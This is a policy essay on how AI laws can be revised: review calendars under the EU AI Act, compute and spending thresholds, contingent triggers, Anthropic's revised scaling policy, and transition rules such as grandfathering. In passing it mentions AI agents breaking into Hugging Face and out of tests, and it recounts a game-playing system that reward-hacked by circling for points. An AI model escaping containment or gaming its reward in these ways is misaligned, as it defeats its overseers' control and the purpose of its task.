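Requiring regulators to act on a review's findings seems to matter less than one might expect. The ozone treaty doesn't require its parties to act on an assessment, yet they have done so repeatedly. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the evidence consistently supported the same conclusion and companies could sell the substitutes. A requirement to act is more useful when an agency would prefer to avoid a decision, as EPA did with lead.

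A legislature could make reviews easier to plan for by promising developers longer notice. For example, a law could let a review tighten or loosen a rule but give developers 18 months before any stricter duty applied. This is safer than fixing the direction of a review in advance, such as by allowing it to shorten an incident-reporting deadline but never lengthen it. A fixed direction would also help developers plan, but it would be a poor choice for most frontier AI rules because nobody knows yet which of them are too weak and which are useless.

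### The EU's digital laws

The European Union writes review dates into most of its digital laws. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel scored eight of these laws, all adopted between 2022 and 2024, on 14 criteria. The criteria include whether regulators must collect data on a law's effects, whether anything specific prompts a revision, which parts can change, and who may propose changes. He found that about three quarters of the laws require some data collection, but only one, the Digital Services Act, requires real-time monitoring. Six of the eight leave it largely to discretion whether a review leads to any action. In all eight, only the European Commission can formally start a revision.

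He gives the AI Act relatively good marks. It creates an AI Board of national representatives that can suggest amendments, and it lists developments that should count in a review, such as changes in technology and new effects on health or rights. But the survey assesses only the text of laws, and McCray and colleagues found no sign that many of the reviews promised in American rules were carried out. The AI Act's high score is therefore weak evidence that its reviews will work, and most of them have not taken place yet.

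Article 112 of the Act contains the timetable. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, sets these dates:

| When | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of prohibited practices |
| By 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | The headings of the high-risk list, transparency duties, supervision, and progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models |
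| By 2 August 2028, once | The AI Office's powers and resources |
| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act |
| By 2 August 2031, once | Enforcement |

The most frequent reviews, held yearly, cover the high-risk list but not the chapter on general-purpose models, which matters most to frontier developers. Apart from the report on energy standards, the Commission does not have to review the duties in that chapter until it evaluates the whole Act in 2029. It can change the compute threshold by delegated act at any time, but it has no deadline for considering a change. A developer just below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations therefore gets no scheduled signal about it, unlike a company that sells software for screening job applicants, which gets one every year about its place on the high-risk list.

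The Commission must carry out these reviews, but it has a good deal of freedom over what it does next. After a yearly review, it only has to send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. The 2029 report must come with a proposal to amend the Act, but only "where appropriate". Schrepel says that under paragraph 10 the Commission "may" propose revisions in response to new technology or new risks, and he calls the difference between "may" and "shall" decisive. But under the text of that paragraph, the Commission "shall, if necessary" submit proposals. This is only slightly stronger than "may", because the Commission judges what is necessary.

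Under Article 7(3), the Commission can remove a high-risk use from Annex III by delegated act if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Schrepel is therefore wrong to claim that the Commission can add uses but not remove them. The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists, left Article 7 unchanged, and the power to remove uses is still on the list of delegated powers. Adding a use is easier, however. The Commission can add one in an area the list already covers if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses on the list, but to remove one it has to show that the risk is no longer significant. Companies in a listed category therefore should not count on its removal.

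If the Commission skips a review under Article 112, the Parliament, the Council or a member state may be able to sue. EU law required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. It missed the date, and Sweden sued in the EU's General Court and won in 2015. In a suit over a skipped review, as with EPA's deadlines, the court would rule on whether the Commission had acted and leave the substance to the Commission.

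The Act meets McCray and colleagues' first condition better than their second. National authorities must give the Commission the information it requests, and the AI Office must develop a method for assessing risk levels. The four-year reviews must also cover fines, the resources of national authorities and the number of new companies on the market. These figures will show how the law is operating but will provide little evidence of whether it prevents harm. Article 112 does not set up a research programme comparable to the one Congress funded on airborne particles. California's yearly recommendations on its definitions have the same weakness and are not binding.

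### A revision nobody had scheduled

The first large revision of the AI Act did not come from any of the reviews in Article 112. The Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it intended to change the Act, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, more than two years before the first of the four-year reviews was due. Among other things, they postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027.

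The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), an essay by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, mentions another explanation, which may also be true, that the Trump administration had pressed the EU to loosen its rules for large American companies. A developer that followed the progress of the standards could have guessed in 2025 that a delay was likely, while one that followed only the official review calendar would have expected no change before 2028.

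The same amendments ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Here the preamble does mention the Commission's duty to keep the list of prohibited practices under review, but it justifies the bans by the spread of "nudification" apps and cites no findings from a yearly review. The duty may have made the change easier to defend, though lawmakers would probably have acted without it.

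A review calendar therefore gives companies less certainty than it seems to. It commits a government to reviewing a rule by a certain date but does not prevent earlier changes. To keep rules stable between reviews, a legislature would also have to promise not to change them except in emergencies. The EU has made no such promise, which benefited companies that wanted the delay in 2026.

### The case for regular revision

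*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper published by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default approach to new technology. It bases this recommendation on four features that emerging technologies often share: regulators know little about them at first, the technologies keep changing, they may bring extreme harms or benefits, and people react to the rules. Periodic review helps with the first two because it lets regulators correct early guesses and keep up with later changes.

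Reviews help less with extreme harms, for which the paper recommends working through scenarios in advance. The fourth problem is what the paper calls "reactive" risk. Companies may find ways around a rule or organise against it, so the paper suggests preparing for the harm that still occurs as well as trying to prevent it.

Companies can plan around a review schedule. McCray and colleagues were puzzled that neither industry nor its critics campaigned for regular reviews, even though both complain constantly about existing rules. They suggest that companies often prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. Public-interest groups may fear having to fight the same battle "again and again" against opponents with more money. Kenneth Oye, a co-author, added at the London conference that companies expect reviews to make rules stricter and never looser, while regulators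 worry that admitting doubt about a rule will encourage calls to abolish it.

The European debate gave campaigners a reason for their fear. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser describe how groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now, which had worked hard to get the AI Act passed, saw the results "up for grabs" before the Act was fully in force. They still think that regulating anything that keeps changing requires revision. They object to the confidence on both sides, since nobody yet knows the long-term effects of AI. Their criticism is fair, but a small organisation still has to pay for another round of lobbying.

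Frequent reviews can make a useful duty much less likely to survive. Suppose industry has a 10 percent chance of getting the duty removed at each review, and that once removed, it never returns. The duty then has an 81 percent chance of surviving ten years if reviews take place every five years, but only a 35 percent chance if they take place every year. If campaigners could win the duty back at the next review, the loss would be smaller, but companies would have to plan for a duty that kept disappearing and returning.

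The calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that nobody lobbies between reviews. Companies lobbied for the 2026 delay without waiting for a scheduled review. With a schedule, smaller groups at least know when to prepare, and officials have a reason to turn away requests between reviews.

A legislature can also limit which issues are open to lobbying in each review. In an air quality review, a company can dispute the health evidence, but officially EPA does not consider whether a limit is too expensive. An AI law could similarly restrict a yearly review to technical matters, such as how to count training operations or which tests a safety report must include, and leave the question of whether developers need an outside audit to a review every four or five years. Companies would still argue over the technical decisions, some of which would be worth a lot of money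 to them, but audit firms, developers and campaigners would not have to fight over the audit requirement every year.

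## Changes set in advance by thresholds and triggers

Late technical standards were one reason the EU made an unscheduled revision to its AI Act in 2026. A legislature can prepare for events like this delay by writing triggers into the law. A trigger is an event or measurement, named in advance, that either starts a review or automatically changes a duty.

The AI Act has some triggers that apply automatically and others that only start a review. When a model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the heavier duties apply without anyone having to decide. After a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, the Commission still has to decide what to do.

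A trigger that changes a duty automatically is more predictable for firms than one that only starts a review, but it also acts on false alarms. The security test in the earlier example flagged 180 safe models and 80 dangerous ones. A law could reasonably require closer monitoring of every flagged model, but banning them all would take more than two safe models off the market for each dangerous one. With a review, officials can dismiss a false alarm, but they can also dismiss a real one, and developers don't know the outcome when the review begins.

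### What makes a trigger usable

A developer must be able to measure whether a trigger applies to it, ideally before it spends money on development. Outsiders must be able to check the answer, because otherwise each company decides for itself whether the law covers it. The measure should also be hard to game and closely linked to the risk.

Like companies, governments game measures. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. An object is in orbit only once it has completed a full circuit, so the Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path and came down before completing one. Winter and Bullock describe this case in *The governance misspecification problem*. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted a ban that named such missiles.

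A measure for AI that meets all four requirements is hard to find. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the many uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computation used to train it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to measure, but they are often poor proxies for the harms. Wang and colleagues would use them sparingly and regulate what people do with AI instead. Regulating use would not have helped with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because their developer was still testing them.

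A trigger based on what a model can do would track the risk more closely but be hard to apply before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because the law would apply only to models known to have them. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring outsiders to run the tests, but they would first need another rule for which models to test.

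### A fixed line and a moving line

That other rule is usually a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations* notes that a developer can estimate a model's training computation before the run begins, and that a regulator can verify the figure later. But the largest training runs keep growing.

Suppose the largest run today uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and every developer's runs grow fivefold each year. The table follows a firm two years behind the leader and compares a fixed threshold with one set at a fifth of the largest run.

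| | Today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 6.25 × 10²⁸ |
| Firm two years behind | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Fixed threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Threshold at a fifth of the largest run | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |

The firm reaches the fixed threshold in one year, with a run no larger than the leader's run of two years earlier. Today the fixed threshold covers firms up to a year behind the leader, but in three years it will cover firms up to four years behind. The moving threshold always covers firms within a year of the leader, so it won't cover this firm unless the firm narrows its gap to a year.

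The moving threshold is much harder to plan for. A firm that intends to use 4 × 10²⁶ operations next year might expect a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ and so not prepare to comply. If the leader's run only triples, to 1.5 × 10²⁷, the threshold will be 3 × 10²⁶ and the law will cover the firm. The firm may not find out until its own training has finished, and if the leader keeps its figures secret, the firm may not find out even then.

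A regulator could fix most of this by publishing a threshold every January equal to the largest training run completed by the end of the previous year. The threshold would still cover firms less than a year behind the leader, and they would know it before they started training. The regulator would need confidential reports from domestic developers and estimates for foreign ones. It would also need a rule for years in which the leaders improve their models without larger runs, because otherwise no run would exceed the previous record and the law would cover no new models.

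Alternatively, the legislature could write a schedule into the statute, for example tripling the threshold every year. With the growth in the table, after three years the schedule would cover firms up to about two years behind the leader, compared with four years behind under the fixed threshold. Developers would know every figure in advance, though the legislature would have to correct the schedule if growth turned out very different.

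The better design depends on which danger the legislature wants to address. If it worries about unknown abilities that will appear first in the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training run. If it worries about a known danger, such as a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and a model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a larger one. A developer near the threshold therefore needs to know its purpose to guess whether a revision will raise or lower it.

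### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast coverage will grow. In April 2025, about 30 public models had used more than 10²⁵ operations and two had used more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning projected that total computing for AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

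| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations (as in the EU) | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations (as in the three states) | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado attributes the earlier projection of over 200 models above 10²⁶ by 2030 to the research group Epoch AI. The two forecasts are broadly consistent. Maldonado also notes that the 10²⁶ figure dates from President Biden's 2023 order, when no model on the market had reached it.

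These forecasts count models rather than companies, and one developer may release several a year. They include Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe or the United States, but leave out companies that may acquire duties by modifying someone else's model. The number of companies with heavy duties under the American state laws will probably grow much more slowly, because those duties also depend on revenue.

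An individual firm can plan around a fixed threshold fairly easily, since it can see years ahead when its own training runs will cross it. But as the threshold covers more models, the law itself becomes less stable. If a rule covers 80 models, many of them no longer close to the frontier, developers have a good argument for raising the threshold, and regulators have a reason to consider it.

### What computation misses

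A compute threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

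State laws deal with part of this objection by counting reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but they don't count the computation a model uses when it answers. A model often does better when it uses more of this computation, so two companies can get quite different abilities from the same training run.

Developers can also make a small model that keeps much of a large one's ability, for example by distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's outputs. Maldonado reports that New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models but that the March 2026 amendments removed them. A state that wants to cover them will have to decide how much of the large model's computation to count toward the small one's total.

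Ball and Ramakrishnan list other problems with counting operations. Developers increasingly train models on data generated by other models, and training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data. The model would be above the threshold in a state that counts both, and below it in a state that counts only the training. Three statutes with the same threshold could therefore cover different models.

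Computation remains useful as a rough filter. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) calls it "reasonably predictive" of performance and cites researcher Lennart Heim's 2024 argument that reasoning models like o1 did not fundamentally undermine the way laws use computation. His argument is plausible for deciding which companies should file reports, where a mistake does little harm, but would be much less convincing for deciding which models a company may sell.

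Legislators have tried adding a second test. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough computation to expect it to perform as well as such a model had in 2024. The second test would have covered efficient new models that fell below the computation threshold. The final version replaced this test with the minimum training cost described earlier and required a model to exceed both limits, which excluded cheap models. This version was easier for developers to apply, because they can look up a model's cost but have to guess at its performance. However, it would also have missed models like o1-mini.

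### When a measure stops matching its purpose

Winter and Bullock use the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies on a stand-in measure that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. They borrowed the idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race quickly. Instead, it learned to drive in circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, because this earned more points.

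A measure that suits a rule at first can fail later. The 1990s export controls on supercomputers, described earlier, are the closest precedent for compute thresholds. In 1991 the American government restricted exports of any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996, 12,300 million in 1999 and, after three increases in 2000, 85,000 million. The limit grew more than 400-fold in nine years, roughly doubling each year.

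Computer makers at least knew that each change would loosen the rule. But by the late 1990s buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, and a limit on single machines could not prevent this. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

Raising the threshold fixed the first problem (covering too much) but not the second (covering too little). Likewise, a higher compute threshold for AI would exclude ordinary models but still miss distilled ones. Winter and Bullock expect any compute threshold to cover both too much and too little soon after it takes effect, because computation gets cheaper while models need less of it. They cite a simple image-recognition model that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

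They recommend reviewing such rules often, letting agencies update them quickly, and stating each rule's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret it accordingly. However, a purpose clause can make a rule less predictable for firms. If a court may decide that a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is dangerous enough to be covered by a rule with a 10²⁶ threshold, the developer can't rely on the number. A legislature could avoid this by making the purpose clause binding on whoever revises the threshold, but not on whether a particular model was above it.

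Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal testing centre develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the purpose better but have the same drawbacks as other capability triggers.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball later joined the White House science office, but the paper does not represent the government's position.

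Frontier AI resembles banking in that much of the risk comes from how a firm behaves. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly, so the law supervises the bank. An AI developer may fail to protect a valuable algorithm or to vet staff who could sabotage its systems, and neither failure is a property of any model.

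Regulating companies rather than models also removes some uncertainty for developers. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a law that requires a report on each "new model" must define when an adjusted model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require the company to report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

What a billion-dollar spending threshold covers also changes over time, but a company can predict from its own budget when it will cross it. If it spends $250 million this year and doubles its spending annually, it will reach $1 billion in two years. Outsiders can audit last year's spending, though they would find it harder to check planned spending. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that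 the attempt would be easy to spot.

The choice of financial measure affects which companies are covered. A start-up that spent $2 billion on research and had $50 million in revenue would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, but it would not count as a large developer in California, New York or Illinois, which measure revenue. Spending is the better guide to how advanced a company's research is, while revenue shows how easily it can pay for compliance.

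The main weakness of company coverage is that a small company may one day build something very dangerous at low cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer to this. They also accept that a mixed design could be a sensible step. For example, a law could cover all of a company's risky activities once the company has trained a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Laws with several branches

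A contingent statute sets out in advance how duties will change depending on what happens. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators write such laws like a decision tree. For example, a law would restrict children's access to AI if it turned out to harm their education, and give schools more money for it if it helped. He also proposes sliding scales, with safety duties that become stricter as models become more powerful, and total bans on some models past a certain point.

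He argues that this would give developers stability, because they could read in advance how the law would change. The earlier example of the $40 million compliance system shows roughly how much this stability is worth. The developer faced a 30 percent chance of a change that would waste $25 million, so it waited, at a cost of $5 million. Now suppose that the law ties the change to a published indicator. Half the time the indicator is far from the trigger, and the chance of a change is 5 percent. The other half of the time it is close, and the chance is 55 percent, so the average is still 30 percent.

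The developer builds at once when the indicator is far from the threshold, because the expected loss from building is then only $1.25 million, and waits when the indicator is close. Its average cost falls from $5 million to about $3.1 million, and it builds immediately half the time, even though a rule change is no less likely than before.

The benefit depends on choosing a measurable indicator. Skladany suggests triggering unemployment benefits and higher taxes if job losses mount, but a legislature would have to specify how many losses, over what period, and whether AI had to be the cause. Each added true-or-false condition also doubles the number of combinations, so five conditions produce 32, and legislators are unlikely to think through all of them.

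Skladany sees it as an advantage that legislators could always change these laws as technology develops. But this also means that firms can rely on a branch only as long as a majority supports it. The best argument for writing a branch early is that opponents can agree more easily before they know which of them will benefit, which is similar to the argument for early delegation. Once the indicator approaches the trigger, those who would lose have a strong reason to ask for an amendment.

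### Duties that wait for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the argument over regulation, propose a trigger based on the cost of compliance. They expect AI systems to take over much of the compliance work, such as testing models, writing transparency reports and watching for security incidents. A legislature could therefore pass a safety law now and let it take effect only once AI can do most of the work it requires.

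Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. At present, experts have to assess such models largely by hand, and a small company may not be able to afford them. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which

- wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of the models outside the law, and missed no more than 1 percent of those inside it
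- cost no more than $10,000 per model
- was available to every affected company on fair terms
- produced a summary that a person could easily review.

A compute threshold makes sure that only rich companies bear the cost of a rule. This trigger would instead limit the cost for everyone, and it would encourage companies to develop compliance tools by promising a market for them. It would not help with duties that automation can't perform or speed up, such as guarding a data centre's doors or waiting a required six months before release.

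O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main danger, which is that AI models may gain a harmful ability before there is a tool that makes the law cheap to follow. They also warn that someone could use an automated test for dangerous biological abilities as a training signal to build a dangerous model.

The 1 percent limits would also be hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a tool missed no more than one dangerous model in a hundred, a regulator would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, even if it made no mistakes. Nobody has 300 such models, so the Secretary would have to accept weaker evidence or leave the law inactive. And if only one model in a hundred were dangerous, half the models flagged by a tool at the 1 percent limits would be safe.

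A final start date would ensure that the law took effect even if the tool was never built. The duty could begin when the tool was ready or on 1 January 2029, whichever came first. Developers would then know the latest date to prepare for, and those that wanted cheaper compliance would have a deadline for building the tool. The EU considered combining a trigger and a final date in a similar way for its high-risk duties, with the arrival of technical standards as the trigger, before it settled on fixed dates.

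### Anthropic's promise to pause

Frontier developers have also set triggers for themselves. Skladany considers these voluntary commitments insufficient because they don't bind every developer and carry no penalties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best test so far of how long such commitments last.

Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for a model that reached a certain level of capability, for instance in helping someone make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not provide those safeguards in time.

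Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company also turned some planned safeguards, including a demanding security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguards it already had. In return, it promised regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

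Anthropic gave two main reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that if the company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The second reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

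The reasons point to different faults in the trigger. A policy can deal with ambiguity by saying in advance how an inconclusive test counts. Anthropic had done this in practice in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed. That was manageable for a set of safeguards, but stopping all training on an inconclusive test would be a much greater burden. To deal with the competition problem, the policy needed an escape clause, such as a promise to pause unless a rival had already released an equally capable model.

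Critics objected that the original policy had no such clause. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy would change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on other companies doing the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the old commitments and now have less reason to believe new ones. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside the company, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. He did not work there when Anthropic made them, so he was somewhat like a new legislative majority revising laws passed by its predecessors.

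The critics have the stronger argument about the pause. Anthropic's findings about biology tests were new evidence that justified new thresholds. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and the company could have made its promise to pause conditional then. That promise would have been weaker, but outsiders would have known how much they could rely on it.

Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, making four in about three months. It publishes marked-up copies of the changes and keeps an archive of old Roadmap goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The archive records, for example, that on 6 October 2026 Anthropic met a target, due in January 2027, for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards. Outsiders can therefore see what Anthropic changes, but they can't prevent it.

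Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The announcement came nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause, which had covered training rather than releases. The halt shows that a developer may hold back without a trigger, but a customer planning to build a product on the next model could not have predicted it from a published test.

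Under American state law, a trigger that a developer writes into its frontier framework binds the developer only until it publishes a new version. Legislators could let stricter versions take effect immediately and delay weaker ones by, say, 90 days. A developer could still weaken its framework, but it could not drop a safeguard the week before its own trigger required it. Somebody would have to decide which versions were weaker, which would have been difficult for Anthropic's Version 3.0 because it removed a pause but added outside reviews.

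## How old rules give way to new ones

Almost every revision needs a transition rule, which sets out how the new rule treats products, investments and conduct that predate it. A 90-day wait before a developer may weaken its own framework is one example. If New York required every frontier model to pass a new test, it would also have to decide whether models already on sale must pass it, and by when, and that decision could cost a developer more than the test itself.

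### The tools

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The new rule binds everybody after a delay | Illinois gave large developers almost 18 months before their first audit |
| Phased dates | Different duties start at different times | The EU's AI Act banned some practices in February 2025 and began its duties for general-purpose models that August |
| Grandfathering | Existing products stay under the old rule, for a time or for good | American power plants built before 1970 escaped the stricter pollution standards for new plants |
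| Safe harbour | A firm that followed the old rule can't be punished for it later | Since 1947, American employers have had a defence against some wage claims if they relied in good faith on the labour agency's written interpretation, even one it later withdrew |
| Compensation | The government pays for the loss | Germany agreed in 2020 to pay two lignite companies €4.35 billion for giving up coal power early |

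Advance notice reduces losses most for equipment that wears out quickly. Suppose compliance systems last three years, and firms bought theirs at times spread evenly over the last three. A new rule that makes them all useless tomorrow destroys half their original value on average. With 18 months' notice, the average loss falls to an eighth, because half the systems would have needed replacing by then. For power plants that last 40 years, the same notice only reduces the average loss from 50 to 46 percent. Energy regulators therefore have more reason to use grandfathering or compensation, while an AI regulator can prevent most of the waste by announcing changes early.

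Grandfathering would also encourage firms like the developer in the earlier $40 million example to build early, but economists disagree about whether governments should offer it.

### Should firms bear the risk of new laws?

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty. Nobody compensates a company when its customers change their minds or a rival invents something better, and the prospect of such losses makes companies look ahead. Like Kydland and Prescott, Kaplow (2003) uses a flood plain as his example in *Transition Policy*. People who expect the government to pay for flood damage build too much there, because they keep the profits and pass on the losses. Companies that expect relief from new laws will similarly invest too much in things the law is likely to restrict.

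Suppose a developer can build a security system for $10 million that meets today's rule, or one for $12 million that would also meet a stricter rule. The developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rule will tighten, and upgrading the cheaper system would then cost $8 million. If the developer expects to pay for that upgrade, the cheaper system costs $13.2 million on average, so it builds the better one. If it expects the cheaper system to be grandfathered, it builds that one, and the public is left with weaker security when new evidence shows that stronger security is needed.

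The usual argument for giving firms relief when a rule changes is that they relied on the old one. Kaplow calls this circular, because firms can reasonably expect relief only where governments usually give it. A legislature therefore can't use those expectations to decide whether to give relief. He also points out that people who ask for compensation for losses from a new law seldom propose taxing the gains it brings to others.

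His argument has limits, which he set out more carefully in 2003 after admitting to some "excessive exuberance" in his earlier work. Much of it assumes that the new rule is an improvement. Shielding firms from a harmful reform does some good, and delaying that reform forever would be best. This matters for AI because many changes to the rules have followed elections or lobbying. The public gains if a developer foresees that agents will break out of tests and builds better containment, but it gains little if a developer correctly guesses the result of a close Senate vote. Protecting firms from political reversals would therefore discourage less foresight that is useful to the public, but a legislature is unlikely to admit that its own reform is a political reversal.

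Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, considers how the precautions a firm has already taken affect whether it should adopt better ones. In one example, a firm's safety device leaves a 7 percent chance of an accident that would do $700,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $49,000. A better device would cost $20,000 and cut the chance to 5 percent, lowering expected harm to $35,000. The firm should keep its old device, because the new device and the remaining expected harm would total $55,000. A new firm, which has no device yet, should buy the better one. If the possible harm turns out to be $900,000, the best new device costs $22,000 and cuts the chance to 4 percent. The old firm should then switch too, because its total falls from $63,000 to $58,000.

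Practical costs such as maintenance and disruption can also reverse the result. Switching would be worthwhile in the $700,000 case if maintaining the old device cost $9,000, and wasteful in the $900,000 case if fitting the new one caused $8,000 of disruption.

This argument concerns waste, not what firms deserve, and it applies only to durable precautions, whose benefits continue after the firm has paid for them. If a firm must pay for a precaution again each month, like inspecting a tank for leaks, there is no past investment to preserve and the new rule should apply to everyone. Grandfathering is also unnecessary where a firm pays for all the harm it causes, since the firm will then decide for itself whether an upgrade is worthwhile. Shavell thinks the case against grandfathering is misleading when applied to safety standards, because a firm must obey a standard even when the upgrade costs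 more than the harm it prevents.

But he concedes part of Kaplow's point. Firms may enter a harmful business early to be exempt later, which makes grandfathering less attractive than his basic model suggests.

Kaplow and Shavell also differ over insurance. Kaplow expects cautious investors to insure themselves or spread their money, and notes that large companies with many shareholders hardly need to. Shavell (2024), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replies that insurance against new laws is largely unavailable because one law can cause losses for many policyholders at once. He concludes that new standards should be somewhat milder than they would otherwise be. This reasoning is stronger for a start-up whose founders have all their money in it than for Google.

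### A released model and an unfinished one

Suppose researchers find that removing certain biology texts from the training data makes a model much less useful for building a weapon, and a legislature requires this filtering. Filtering prevents $40 million of expected harm for every year a model is in use. Training a model costs $100 million, and filtering costs almost nothing.

A developer has one model on sale, with a year of use left. Retraining it would cost $100 million and prevent $40 million of harm, so on Shavell's reasoning the law should leave it alone. The developer also has a model in training that it will sell for 18 months, so filtering would prevent $60 million of harm. Restarting would waste what the developer has already spent, so it should restart only if training is less than 60 percent complete. If restarting would delay the release, that threshold would be lower. Models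 whose training has not begun should comply.

If the legislature also requires developers to watch for customers trying to make weapons, however, that duty should cover the released model almost at once, because monitoring is a monthly cost for old and new models alike. Old models should therefore be exempt only from the parts of a law that would mean redoing expensive work. But if the developer has published the model's weights, neither duty would achieve much, because other people hold copies that the developer can't monitor or recall.

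Kaplow's worry applies most strongly to unfinished models. A developer that expects a law to exempt training runs that are far along has a reason to hurry, and outsiders can't easily check how far along a run is. A legislature could weaken this incentive by exempting only runs that were at least 60 percent complete on the day it published the bill. Developers who expected a bill could still rush before it was published, but rushing afterward wouldn't earn them the exemption.

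An exemption from new rules should also expire. When Shavell wrote, many power plants from before 1970 were still running and produced most of the industry's air pollution. He criticised their exemption for having no time limit and for continuing after any modification that did not raise emissions. A plant could be largely rebuilt without new pollution controls, even though a rebuild is often the cheapest time to install them. AI models usually go out of use within a few years, but developers keep retraining and updating them. If an exemption ended at the next major retraining, the new rules would apply when better safeguards are cheap to add, but a developer might also delay a retraining that would have made the model safer.

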